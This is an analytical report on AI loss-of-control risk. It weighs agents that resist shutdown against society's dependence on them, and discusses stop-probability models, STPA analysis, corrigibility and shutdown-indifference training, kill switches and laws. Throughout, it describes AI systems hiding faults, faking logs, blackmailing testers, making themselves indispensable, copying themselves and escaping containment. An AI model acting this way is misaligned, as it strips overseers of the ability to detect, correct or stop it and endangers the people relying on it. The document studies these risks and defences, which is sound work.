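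Competition gives a hospital a reason to replace a bad agent with a better one, but not to keep paying schedulers it hardly ever needs. A hospital that keeps them is at a disadvantage if its rivals save the money. Regulators can require the hospital to keep them, but companies that profit from AI will lobby against the rule, and the government may depend on those companies for revenue. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* adds that institutions can improve and still fall behind if the systems they regulate improve faster.

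Jedlička doesn't claim that correction is certain. He expects people whose livelihoods depend on AI to form a political bloc to defend it, and he accepts that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order. He also allows that gradual disempowerment could continue for a long time before unrest interrupts it, and that people might lose control permanently.

His objection refutes the idea that disempowerment is inevitable or will look the same everywhere, but it doesn't show that people will act in time. Voters, workers and regulators have the most power to correct the drift while institutions still need them, but that is also when the danger is hardest to see.

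### Resistance and dependence together

The first two threat models each leave people a way out. People who don't depend on a resisting system can stop it by drastic means and do without it, and if a system they depend on doesn't resist, they can build a substitute while it runs. If a system both resists and is essential, people could be left with neither option.

This third threat model starts with a system that does essential work and has a goal that stopping it would interrupt. The system may not need to be nearly as capable as those Carlsmith describes, because people have already given it much of what a system nobody relied on would have to steal. For example, a scheduling agent with a hidden goal of avoiding correction already has access to staff records, theatre bookings and the managers' inboxes.

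| Step | What must go wrong | Seen so far |
|---|---|---|
| People rely on the system for essential work | They let their other ways of doing it lapse | Individual organisations have become dependent on AI systems |
| Its job gives it access and influence | Its permissions grow and nobody reviews them | Some agents already have real access; much wider access is a forecast |
| It uses people's reliance to hide faults or delay a stop | Staff can't check its work without its help | Models have deceived and blackmailed people in staged tests; no known case of one exploiting dependence |
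| It obstructs a substitute | People let it plan, test or run the replacement | Conjecture |
| People can neither stop it nor manage without it | No independent group keeps the skills or equipment to take over | Conjecture |

Reliance makes the system's misbehaviour harder to detect, because managers who can't draw up a rota can't easily tell a bad one from a good one. It also gives the system bargaining power, even if it never makes a threat. The hospital's agent could warn the chief executive that halting it would mean cancelling 40 operations. The warning might be true, and an honest agent would say the same thing, so she can't tell from the warning alone whether the agent is informing her or trying to save itself.

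Two problems that are manageable separately can become unmanageable together, as the stopping threshold shows. Suppose an operator would bear all of a possible $10 billion harm. The true chance of that harm is 10%, but a system that conceals its faults can make it look like 2%.

| What the operator believes | Stopping costs $10 million (threshold 0.1%) | Stopping costs $500 million (threshold 5%) |
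|---|---|---|
| The true 10% chance of harm | Stops the system | Stops the system |
| A concealed risk that looks like 2% | Stops the system | Leaves it on |

Neither concealment nor dependence alone prevents the operator from stopping the system. With both, the operator leaves it on to save $500 million and takes on an expected loss of $1 billion. The numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. Dependence makes people need stronger evidence before they will stop a system, and concealment weakens the evidence they get.

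The most worrying early sign would be resistance and dependence growing in the same system. Managers might notice that tests of the backup keep failing for reasons only the main system can explain, or that the main system always recommends giving itself more work. Either could be innocent, since backups do fail and giving more work to a good agent may be reasonable. An independent team would have to check, and could only do that if it had kept the necessary skills.

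Together, the two mechanisms could make recovery unlikely earlier than either would alone. As long as stopping the system without a substitute remained intolerable, the system would only have to obstruct each attempt to build one. This could happen even if the system never escaped to hidden computers and people still had some of the relevant skills.

### Can a system make itself indispensable?

A system that wanted to avoid being stopped might deliberately make people depend on it. It could recommend dismissing the last human scheduler, store records in a form only it can read, or take on small extra jobs until every department used it. None of this would look like resistance, and each step could save the hospital money. Stix and colleagues raise a similar possibility, that advanced systems might manipulate people into giving them more access and permissions. No deployed system is known to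 have made itself indispensable to avoid being stopped, so for now this is conjecture.

A product can also become hard to leave without any system intending it. Suppose two companies each sell a scheduling agent to 100 hospitals. The agents are equally good, but only the first stores its records in a standard format, which makes it easier to leave. Each year, 20% of its remaining customers drop it, while 5% drop the second agent. If neither company finds new customers, after five years about 33 hospitals still use the first agent and 77 use the second. The second agent's market share has risen from 50% to 70%, although neither agent did anything to keep its customers.

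This is selection, because products that people find hard to give up last longer and so make up more of what remains. Companies may reinforce this selection by copying whatever keeps customers, as the makers of some companion apps may have done with manipulative replies to users who say goodbye. OpenAI's brief restoration of GPT-4o shows that users' attachment can lead a company to bring a model back, whether or not the model has any aim of its own.

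Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar process in culture, where ideas can spread because they are good at spreading, even if they harm people. In the past, an idea that badly damaged the communities holding it tended to disappear with them. AI systems could remove that limit by keeping such ideas in circulation without human believers.

Their early example is "Sydney", an unstable and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. People wrote about it online, the text ended up in the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. The harm was small, and companies now usually modify their models to prevent it. Sydney shows that a pattern of behaviour can outlast the product it came from, but it doesn't show that users become unable to leave a product.

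Investigators could test whether a system became indispensable deliberately or through selection by checking whether it behaves differently when it learns that someone plans to replace it. An agent that starts giving worse advice about its replacement only after reading about the plan is probably responding to the plan. If its records are equally hard to export whether or not it knows about the plan, the product's design is a better explanation. A negative result wouldn't rule out deliberate behavior, because a clever system might notice the test.

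Selection could also help a system that resists being stopped, even if that system did nothing to make itself necessary. Suppose a harmless scheduling agent becomes essential to a hospital over five years because its records are hard to export. The supplier then replaces the model inside it with a more capable one that has unwanted goals. The new model inherits its predecessor's permissions and the staff's trust, and the hospital still can't manage without the agent.

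## How should a risk analysis weigh the two?

Suppose the hospital can afford only one safety improvement this year. Engineers could make the halt command harder for the agent to evade, or the hospital could hire schedulers to keep drawing up rotas by hand. To choose, the chief executive needs to know how much each would raise the chance of stopping the agent if it became dangerous.

A risk analysis can roughly estimate the chance that people stop a hazardous system as *d* × *a* × *s*, where *d* is the chance that somebody notices the hazard, *a* is the chance that somebody then decides to stop the system, and *s* is the chance that the stop then succeeds. The numbers in the table are illustrative, and *d* is 0.8 throughout.

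| | Agent obeys (s = 0.95) | Agent resists (s = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital can manage without it (a = 0.9) | 68% | 36% |
| Hospital depends on it (a = 0.4) | 30% | 16% |

A better halt command that brings s back to 0.95 adds 32 percentage points if the hospital can manage without the agent, but only 14 if the hospital depends on it, because the command helps only when somebody gives it. If schedulers bring a back to 0.9, that adds 38 points if the agent obeys and 20 if it resists. A hospital with both problems would gain 52 points by fixing both, which is more than the sum of the separate gains of 14 and 20.

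If that hospital can afford only one improvement, it should hire the schedulers, because they more than double a, while the new command slightly less than doubles s. The better choice depends on the starting values. If s had been 0.2, the new command would have added 24 points and the schedulers only 8.

The calculation has no factor for the fourth step, coping without the system, though fear of not coping already lowers a. People may reverse a stop within days, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, so an analyst who cares whether the stop lasts would need to add the chance that it does.

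### Where the calculation misleads

Multiplying the three numbers is valid because each is the chance of a step given the earlier ones, but it is a mistake to change one number and assume the others stay the same. An agent that resists a halt may also hide the nights when the cardiac ward is short of nurses. If that lowers d to 0.4, the chance of stopping the agent falls from 36% to 18%, even in a hospital that could easily manage without it, and the better halt command adds only 16 points.

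The essay *Engineering a Safer World*, which applies safety engineer Nancy Leveson's book of the same name, breaks control into sensing, understanding, deciding and acting. Unlike ordinary machinery, a capable AI agent could deliberately interfere with all four, for example by faking the logs its operator reads or by lobbying the regulator that might restrict it. One ability could therefore lower d, a and s together.

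Visible resistance can also raise a, because it is evidence that something is wrong. Suppose the managers think there is a 10% chance that their agent is hazardous, and it then interferes with a test halt. If hazardous agents interfere half the time and harmless ones 5% of the time, the chance that their agent is hazardous rises to 53%. But if unclear instructions make harmless agents interfere 40% of the time, it rises only to 12%. The managers therefore need to know how often harmless agents interfere to judge how worried to be. An agent that foresees their reaction has a reason to hide its resistance.

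All three chances can fall even if the AI system doesn't resist. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) examines how a typical AI developer might lose control of coding agents its own staff use. The same policies govern the agents, the people who review their code and the software that monitors them. Over several months, staff may grant exceptions, delete monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and leave the number of reviewers unchanged as the agents produce more code. Each decision is reasonable, but all of them weaken control and respond to the same pressures. If d, a and s each fell by a tenth, the 68% in the table would become 50%.

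The calculation also leaves out time. Carlucci and colleagues identify one failure as a kill command that arrives after the agent has done the harm, perhaps because an alert sat in a queue or approval was slow. The calculation would count this as a success, because somebody noticed the problem and decided to stop the agent, and the agent stopped. It is better to define s as the chance that the stop succeeds *in time*.

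A more basic problem is that nobody knows the real values of d, a and s. Carlucci and colleagues note that analysts of cyberattacks have a standard list of the steps in an attack and decades of data on attackers. For loss of control, there is no agreed list of steps, no catastrophe has ever happened, and tests of what models tend to do are immature. The calculation is still useful for comparing improvements and finding hidden assumptions, but a hospital board shouldn't treat its result as a forecast.

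### Comparing the two risks

Besides the chance that an attempt to stop the system fails, an analyst has to consider how often each problem arises, how much harm it could do, and how hard it would be to recover.

| | Goal-directed resistance | Dependence-driven persistence |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Common in some staged tests; few clear cases outside them | Probably common in mild forms, but nobody has counted |
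| Severity | Limited so far; possibly extreme with more capable systems | Usually limited to one organisation; possibly extreme if a whole society depends on the same systems |
| Speed | Could unfold within hours | Builds over months or years, though the hazard may appear suddenly |
| Reversibility | Poor once copies are running out of reach | Fairly good while people can still build a substitute |
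| Adapts to countermeasures | Yes, if the system is capable enough | Not by itself, but those who profit from the system may fight restrictions |
| Measurable in advance | Poorly, because models may recognise tests | Fairly well, by trying to work without the system |

The shortage of recorded resistance is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. By a statistical rule of thumb, if something hasn't happened in *n* independent trials, its true rate is probably below 3/n. If the hospital's agent obeys all of 1,000 test halts, its true rate of disobedience is probably below 0.3%. But that estimate applies only to this agent in similar conditions. It is very weak evidence about a more capable replacement, or about an agent that resists only when it expects to succeed, since such an agent would have a perfect record until it found a good opportunity.

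Casper and Mindermann (2026) note in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst the model could do. The systems are also changing, and some agents already earn cryptocurrency to pay their own running costs. Still, limited evidence can't show that the risk is large. Casper and Mindermann call the assessment of loss of control "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science", and describe the experiments so far as evidence of particular abilities, not that current systems could cause a full loss of control.

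Dependence poses the opposite problem because it is easy to find and to overrate. Most organisations that rely on an AI system will never have an urgent reason to stop it. When one does, the harm is usually local. A catastrophe would require many organisations to need to stop their systems at the same time.

Suppose 1,000 hospitals depend on scheduling agents, and each agent has a 1% chance per year of developing a serious fault. On average, ten hospitals a year will be affected. If the faults are independent, the number will almost never exceed 30, and neighbouring hospitals can take the patients. If all the hospitals use the same model and share its faults, the average is still ten, but all 1,000 will be affected together in about one year in 100, and none in the other years. The number of dependent hospitals is the same in both cases, so an analyst also needs to know how many of them could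 fail for the same reason and whether they share a fallback.

These comparisons imply different priorities for different organizations. The hospital can't do much about how the supplier trains its model, but it can find out in a day whether its wards could work without the agent. A company developing the most capable models has more reason to worry about resistance, since it will usually be the first to run a system that might be good at it.

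### How to tell which problem it is

When a system stays on after somebody has found a serious fault, an investigator can try changing one thing at a time.

To test for suspected dependence, the hospital could borrow experienced schedulers for two weeks, give them all the records they need to replace the agent, and ask the chief executive again whether to halt it. If she now agrees, she probably refused before because she had no substitute. If she still refuses, she may doubt the fault report or think she lacks the authority. If she gives the order and the agent keeps going, something other than dependence is keeping it running.

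People have to be willing to accept the replacement. GPT-4o's most attached users had a newer model the day the old one was withdrawn and still wanted the old one, so this test would have failed to detect their dependence. The hospital should also prepare the borrowed schedulers' records without the agent's help, in case it tries to make them look incompetent.

If the agent interferes with a halt, its operators should clarify the instruction. They can tell it that a halt takes priority over the rota, explain exactly how to comply, and give it a way to check who sent the order. If that ends the interference, as it did in Google DeepMind's version of the maths task, the operators have a practical fix for that setting. The agent may still have been protecting its task before the instruction was clarified.

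If the interference continues, engineers can repeat the halt command when the agent has no work left. An agent that was only protecting its unfinished rota would then have no reason to interfere. A software bug that puts the command at the back of the queue should still be present, and an agent that had learned to value staying on for its own sake would still have a reason to interfere, so engineers would have to examine the code and the agent's actions to tell these two apart.

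Even the identity check can mislead. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* describes how a system pursuing its own goals might tamper with the check and claim that its real operator is an impostor. Observers could not tell this from sensible caution unless they separately confirmed that the order was genuine. An agent that recognises any of these tests may also behave well only during them.

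### Which danger should come first?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president, give priority to the risk from goal-directed systems. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), their book's central claim is that building superhuman AI will, by default, lead to losing control of it. The leading companies are trying to build systems that can do anything a person can, and MIRI's *The Problem* argues that recent progress seems to have brought this within reach. Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), an interview with Soares, discusses the idea that developers grow these systems instead of crafting them, and that training can leave them with "alien drives".

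Yudkowsky and Soares also expect such a system to defeat an off-switch, because they think a superintelligence could copy itself everywhere. The Spectator observes in its account of the book that a machine that had to trick or bribe people would be showing its weakness, because they could still switch it off. On Yudkowsky and Soares's view, s is close to zero in the d, a, s calculation. If s is 0.01, the chance of a stop is at most 1%, however vigilant and willing people are. It would then make sense to focus on preventing anyone from building the system.

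This camp also considers the decision to stop. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, MIRI's head told a Canadian parliamentary committee that an off-switch for AI development means having the technical, institutional and legal ability to restrict it if there is the political will. A government with that ability could still lack the will to use it if its economy depended on AI.

A review in Lawfare argues that the book leaves three questions open: how hard it is to align AI with what people want, whether a misaligned system would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. These gaps seriously weaken an argument that disaster is nearly certain, but they do less damage to the argument for precautions, which requires only a substantial chance that the answers are bad.

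Others worry more about gradual reliance. According to *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a forum post, power will slowly pass to AI systems unless something more dramatic goes wrong first, even if developers learn to make AI do what its users want. That is a good reason not to rely on solving alignment alone. But the post also accepts that a failure of alignment could cause a disaster sooner, so it largely agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that resistance is dangerous and disagrees mainly about whether preventing it would be enough.

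Gradual reliance is also hard to prevent at the source. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* points out that it starts with capable AI, which people want, so efforts must focus mostly on managing how society uses AI. Jedlička objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume AI progress will continue uninterrupted. If progress stalled, people would have more time to notice their dependence and rebuild what they had lost.

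The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt the case for putting goal-directed systems first. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute), they call catastrophic misalignment a *speculative* risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers briefly gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before better measurements ruled out an impact. Nuclear war, by contrast, is a real possibility that more observation is unlikely to rule out. They also reject cost-benefit calculations based on probabilities of AI catastrophe, because forecasters have neither similar past events nor a precise model to work from, and their guesses often differ by orders of magnitude.

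They mainly argue that AI systems have to earn people's trust. If a robot stole paperclips because somebody had asked for them as quickly as possible, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone let it run a factory. They regard deception as an important engineering problem that AI can help solve.

This argument assumes that people will respond to early failures by stopping the system. The hospital in the second story did notice a serious failure, but by then it depended on the agent too much to stop it. Giving a system more important work gradually protects people only if they can still take that work away. Dependence therefore weakens one of the strongest reasons for doubting that resistance will lead to disaster.

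Narayanan and Kapoor favour *resilience*, the capacity to limit harm and recover from it, over keeping powerful AI in a few hands. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they argue that restricting access relies on a single chokepoint, which could fail if someone found a cheaper way to train models. Restricting access could also leave many organisations relying on the same model, a risk they compare to the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

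They concede that some of their own proposals, such as releasing powerful models openly, could make a superintelligence harder to control. A government that took Yudkowsky and Soares's advice, however, might make dependence on a few suppliers worse. Many measures help with either problem, including early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and requirements to report incidents.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the view that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it without aligning it. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of arguments about AI risk, also finds disagreement about how quickly decisive capabilities could emerge. Slow progress would give people time to catch a resisting system while it was still bad at resisting, but if progress is fast, a weak agent could become unstoppable before people have fixed the first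 problems.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) revised part of their position in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, after the attacks by AI agents in the summer of 2026. They say they had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking. They now think companies urgently need better ways to control their agents, and expect extra money to do more good if spent on control than on alignment.

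They still think the incidents support their *continuity hypothesis*, because the agents' behaviour became public while the agents were far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their tracks. That is some evidence for gradual progress, but people found out by luck as well as skill. Hugging Face caught its attackers before OpenAI knew what its agents were doing, and Anthropic took months to find a January attack in its own transcripts. The sample is also biased, since agents that hid their tracks well would not be in it.

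### One analysis for both

An analyst doesn't have to settle this dispute to examine a particular system. Safety engineers have long used a method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) on complicated systems that can fail even when every part works. It comes from Leveson's accident model, STAMP, which treats accidents as failures of control. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, describes its four stages:

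1. List the losses that people want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Map the people and machines that control the system, the orders they can give and the feedback they receive.
3. Work out how each order could be unsafe.
4. Explain what could cause each unsafe case.

For the hospital, the loss is an injured patient, and the hazard is a cardiac ward without a trained nurse. The map includes the chief executive, the ward managers, the technician who sends the halt command, the supplier and the agent. In STPA, analysts check whether an order could be missing, unnecessary, badly timed or in force for the wrong length of time. Either goal-directed resistance or dependence-driven persistence could make the halt command go wrong in each of these ways.

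| What goes wrong with the halt | Because of dependence | Because of resistance |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody orders it when necessary | The chief executive can't face cancelling operations | The agent hides the short-staffed nights |
| Somebody orders an unnecessary one | Staff halt a sound backup to save money, since they trust only the main agent | The agent invents a fault in its replacement, so staff halt the replacement |
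| It comes too late | The hospital spends three weeks looking for schedulers | The agent delays the alert until it has made a copy |
| It doesn't last long enough | The wards demand the agent back by evening | A hidden copy starts issuing rotas again |

The fourth stage also covers orders that are correct but have no effect, such as a timely halt command that the agent ignores. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* lists both mechanisms among the causes of failure. An AI system may comply only with orders that don't interfere with its goals, or the people in charge may be unwilling to stop it because they depend on it. The paper divides this unwillingness into economic, operational, political and psychological kinds. For example, a manager who has staked her reputation on the agent may resist evidence that it is faulty, even if the hospital could easily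 replace it.

Another of its scenarios combines the two mechanisms. A system that understands its operators' aims well may refuse an order because obeying would create a hazard. If somebody tries to halt the hospital's agent at two in the morning, and nobody else can produce a rota by seven, the agent might keep running to protect the patients. This is goal-directed resistance, but it exists because the hospital depends on the agent. In the d, a, s calculation, s would be low, and the remedy would be a stronger switch. With STPA, analysts would also see that a printed rota for the next day might remove the agent's reason to refuse, while a stronger switch alone would leave the wards without a rota.

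Mapping who controls the system can reveal simpler gaps. Carlucci and colleagues searched several AI developers' published safety frameworks and other public material for missing roles. They found a named role with authority to expand a model's use inside the company before an audit, but none with authority to reduce it and none responsible for ordering a pause. The companies may have assigned these jobs privately. But if nobody at the hospital knows who can halt the agent on a Saturday night, the value of a will be low even if the agent is harmless and easy to replace.

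Different analysts using STPA may model the same system differently, and the method doesn't show which of the problems it finds is most likely. Carlucci and colleagues chose not to rank the problems they found because they lacked the operating data. Their analysis of gradual drift also assumes that people and systems are working as well as imperfect conditions allow, which would be false of an agent that was adapting to evade oversight.

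It is also unclear whether the approach would work for AI far more capable than its operators. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* leaves this open, but suggests that if no arrangement of controls would work, the analysis could still be useful by showing designers that they shouldn't build the system.

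## Which safeguards keep a resisting system stoppable?

Engineers can try to build an AI system that has no tendency to resist being stopped, and they can put the means of stopping it out of its reach. A system without that tendency would be safer because it wouldn't look for gaps in its controls. But nobody can yet confirm that a capable model lacks that tendency, so its operators also need controls that work even if it resists.

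### Training a system to accept a stop

Corrigibility training is meant to give a model a general disposition to accept correction. Developers put the model through many situations in which someone interrupts, corrects or halts it, and reward it for complying without delay or tricks. They hope it will behave the same way in situations the training didn't cover.

A system can also learn the wrong lesson from being interrupted. Suppose engineers halt the hospital's scheduling agent whenever it starts to move a nurse off the cardiac ward. The agent fills fewer theatres and earns less reward when it is halted, so it may learn to avoid being halted rather than to leave the nurse where she is. Perez cites a 2016 result by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, who showed that a learning system can come to avoid or seek interruptions, and that engineers can prevent this only with some learning methods.

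A heavy penalty for disobedience doesn't solve the problem either. If an agent loses 1,000 points for ignoring a halt, it will still carry on whenever it expects to gain more than that by doing so. According to *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, the penalty would have to be infinitely larger than any reward for the task. The paper therefore gives the halt absolute priority, so that the agent considers its work only when choosing between options that comply equally well. Such an agent might get very little done if it could always make compliance slightly more certain by checking again for a halt command. Perez adds the condition that "the surrounding infrastructure can handle the resulting transition to a safe state", which a hospital doesn't meet if it has no other way to produce a rota.

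Biyani and colleagues found low failure rates, which suggests that developers have already got most models to stop most of the time, although the study didn't test whether corrigibility training was the reason. A model can also obey too readily. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. Such a model needs something like the signature check in Biyani and colleagues' tests.

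### Agents that don't mind stopping, or want to

Thornley proposes giving an agent preferences only between runs of the same length. The hospital's agent would rather fill ten theatres than eight before stopping at noon, and twenty rather than fifteen before stopping at midnight. But it would have no preference between any run that ends at noon and any that ends at midnight, so it would have no reason to give up anything to change when it stops.

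Thorstad describes a reward scheme called DReST that is meant to train this pattern. The agent does a task many times, choosing a short or a long run each time. The scheme scores each run relative to the best possible for that length, but reduces the score each time the agent repeats a length. If each repeat cuts the score by a tenth, an agent that does four perfect long runs earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73, or about 3.4. An agent that does two perfect runs of each length earns 1 + 1 + 0.9 + 0.9, or 3.8. The agent therefore earns the most by choosing each length equally often and working as well as it can in both.

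In 2026, Cullen and colleagues trained agents this way in gridworlds, which are simple simulated mazes. Thorstad reports that the agents came close to the best possible scores for useful work and for spreading their choices evenly. This shows that the reward works as intended in a tiny world where the agent has few options. A language model might learn to vary the length of its training runs and still treat a real halt command as an obstacle. It might also set up other software to finish its work, and that software may not be indifferent to being stopped. An agent that never uses resources to avoid being stopped would also do nothing to prevent an intruder from halting it, so people would have to guard the switch themselves.

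*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) goes further and proposes making shutdown the system's main goal. Developers would contain the system so that it couldn't switch itself off, and give it useful work as a secondary goal. A system too weak to break out couldn't reach its main goal, so it would do the work. A system capable enough to break out would use that ability to shut itself down. The shutdown would happen when people had most reason to worry about the system's abilities, even if nobody had noticed the danger or given an order.

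So far this proposal is only theoretical, and it could fail in several ways. Perez objects that it relies on developers to "immediately stop creating stronger AI at that point", but they might treat the shutdown as a bug and train it away. The system might also find it easier to frighten people into switching it off than to break out. For example, a scheduling agent that wanted to be halted could leave the cardiac ward with no nurses. A system that wanted to stay off might first act against anyone who could restart it. Training could also instil the wrong goal, as in Marklund and colleagues' thought experiment, where an agent stays on to keep earning credit for steps towards its own shutdown.

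### Six places to halt a running agent

A model can't send an email by itself. It produces a request, and an ordinary program that has access to the email account carries it out. Perez argues that people can therefore stop an agent whatever the model produces, by closing the account or cutting the program's connection. He lists six places where people can halt a running agent.

| Where | Who usually controls it | What a halt there does | What it leaves |
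|---|---|---|---|
| The model | The model's provider | Ends new output | Instructions already issued may still take effect |
| Tool interfaces | The organisation using the agent | Cuts the agent off from a tool, such as the rota database | The program may try again or use another tool |
| The program's server | That organisation or a cloud company | Shuts down the program | Somebody or something can start it elsewhere; the model still serves others |
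| The model's servers | The model's provider | Stops the model answering requests | The program keeps running, with earlier requests under way |
| Chips | The chip maker or a regulator | Withholds computing power | Export controls limit who can buy chips, not what existing chips run |
| Power | A utility or data centre | Turns off the equipment | Effects elsewhere remain, and records of what happened may be lost |

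The hospital probably controls the agent's access to its tools and perhaps the program's server, but it would have to ask other companies to act on the rest. If it blocked the rota database, the program might email its rotas to the wards instead. If the provider stopped the model, queued text messages could still send nurses to the wrong ward. Halting the agent at any of the six places would not recall messages already sent, so the hospital would also need a record of what the agent had done and people to put it right.

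Perez adds that the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face revealed another place to intervene, the shared store of software that OpenAI's agents used to pass messages.

Halting an agent in several places at once would leave fewer gaps, but it requires companies that may never have dealt with each other to act together. Perez found no law or standard that provides for such a coordinated halt or sets its order, and none in force that covers the program's server, the chips or the power supply. Some researchers have proposed chips that stop working unless their licence is regularly renewed. Such chips might stop a copy that nobody could find, but a fault in the licensing system could also halt thousands of harmless systems.

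Except for a chip licence of that kind, these measures work only if people know where the agent is running. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), the RAND study for the British government, warns that containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. External controls are therefore most useful early, while the agent still depends on accounts and machines that its operators can shut off.

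### What have developers built?

OpenAI learned in September 2026 that its automatic shutdown could fail. On 20 September, a research model that was supposed to be offline found a gap in the network's filters and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a question. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), a monitor raised the alarm within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. Nothing in TechSpot's account suggests that the model caused the failure.

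OpenAI responded by pausing training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until 1 October. It decided to start a new training run rather than resume training the model involved. It had already paused some training for two weeks in August. These pauses show that a leading developer will sometimes accept the setback of stopping, but they mostly affected models that no customer relied on.

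By November, OpenAI had a central system for halting research jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes how the system tracks every research job that uses a model and can stop the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains that other models monitor the reasoning and actions of the model doing the job. When a job has to stop, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from its model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request if it doesn't. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from stored copies of earlier permissions, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate it.

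This is a large improvement if it works as described. In the September incident, up to 18 minutes passed before a person acknowledged the alarm, and the run then continued for about 150 more minutes. A 35-second halt at that point would have ended the episode in less than 19 minutes, nearly all of it before anyone responded. Detecting the problem sooner would now save much more time than making the halt faster.

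Control Room also stops model output if Control Room itself breaks down or somebody tampers with it, so a model can't keep running by disabling it. This design is sensible for research, where a false alarm mainly delays work, but it could be dangerous in a hospital that had no other way of producing a rota. Control Room covers research only; OpenAI says it has separate arrangements for taking down the models its customers use.

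OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a post from 18 November, describes the company's wider safeguards. Its most advanced training now runs without live internet access, its strongest models continually test the containment, and staff must review a model before it moves from research to internal use and again before release. OpenAI is also introducing *safety cases*, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about a system's risks, like those used by aviation and nuclear power companies. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run, but called full safety cases an aspiration.

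Requiring a safety case can change what happens when people are undecided about a training run. If the company enforces the requirement, the run stops unless somebody can make a good enough argument for continuing, whereas without a safety case it continues until somebody makes a good enough argument for stopping. A safety case can't halt the run by itself, and the company that writes it may also decide whether it is good enough.

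Other leading developers have published less about how they would halt a model already in use. Perez examined their safety frameworks in early October, before OpenAI announced Control Room:

- *Anthropic* commits to delaying development and deployment in some circumstances, depending partly on what its competitors are doing.
- *Google DeepMind* would withhold a model whose remaining risks were unacceptable, a judgement it makes before deployment.
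- *OpenAI* would halt further development at a critical level of capability until it had specified strong enough safeguards.
- *Microsoft* tells its developers to describe how to roll a system back and how long that takes, but doesn't require them to build the means of interrupting it.

None of the four frameworks commits the company to keeping a running model interruptible. The companies may still be able to stop their models. Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone within hours in June, even though its framework doesn't include this commitment. A written commitment would matter more if a company could halt its model but didn't want to.

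### Who has the legal power to order a stop?

The best-known legal requirement is Article 14(4)(e) of the European Union's AI Act, under which the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The provider must build this in, and the organisation using the system must suspend it if there is reason to think it poses a risk. Public authorities can restrict or recall a product but can't use the stop control themselves. The European Commission can also order a general-purpose model off the market. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act doesn't define a safe state, which is a serious omission for an agent that may have left work half done on several other companies' machines.

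Perez looked at 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that only seven contain a binding requirement to stop a system or service, or to make stopping possible. These come from the EU, California, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only three, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, apply to a system in operation. The others mostly provide for suspending a service or ending someone's right to use it. Vietnam's law divides responsibility most clearly, requiring companies to act after a serious incident and allowing government agencies to order a temporary suspension.

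The proportion depends partly on how Perez counts. Thirteen of the 40 are similar American state laws on companion chatbots, none with a binding stop. Counting those as one would make it seven out of 28, which is still only a quarter. The count also includes company policies and voluntary standards, which could hardly be binding. Perez has better support for his claim that no American law specific to AI lets officials halt a running system.

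The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), a 2026 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require companies to be able to stop an AI system's output, cut off some or all of its users, and shut it down. It would cover systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop and earned at least $500 million in the previous year. After certain incidents, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to take these steps. The company could appeal within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force during the appeal.

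Those incidents include sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction and a system hiding its actions from a monitor, so the Secretary wouldn't have to wait for deaths or heavy losses. But the bill excludes anything that happens in structured testing. The sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI confirmed its part in the Hugging Face attack, which began in a test of an unreleased model. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes both facts, which suggest that the bill might not have covered the attack.

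The penalty for defying an emergency order would be up to $20 million a day. A company that earned $20 billion a year from a model would take in about $55 million a day, so paying the penalty while it fought the order might be cheaper than complying. The government could also ask a court to intervene, which would probably worry the company more.

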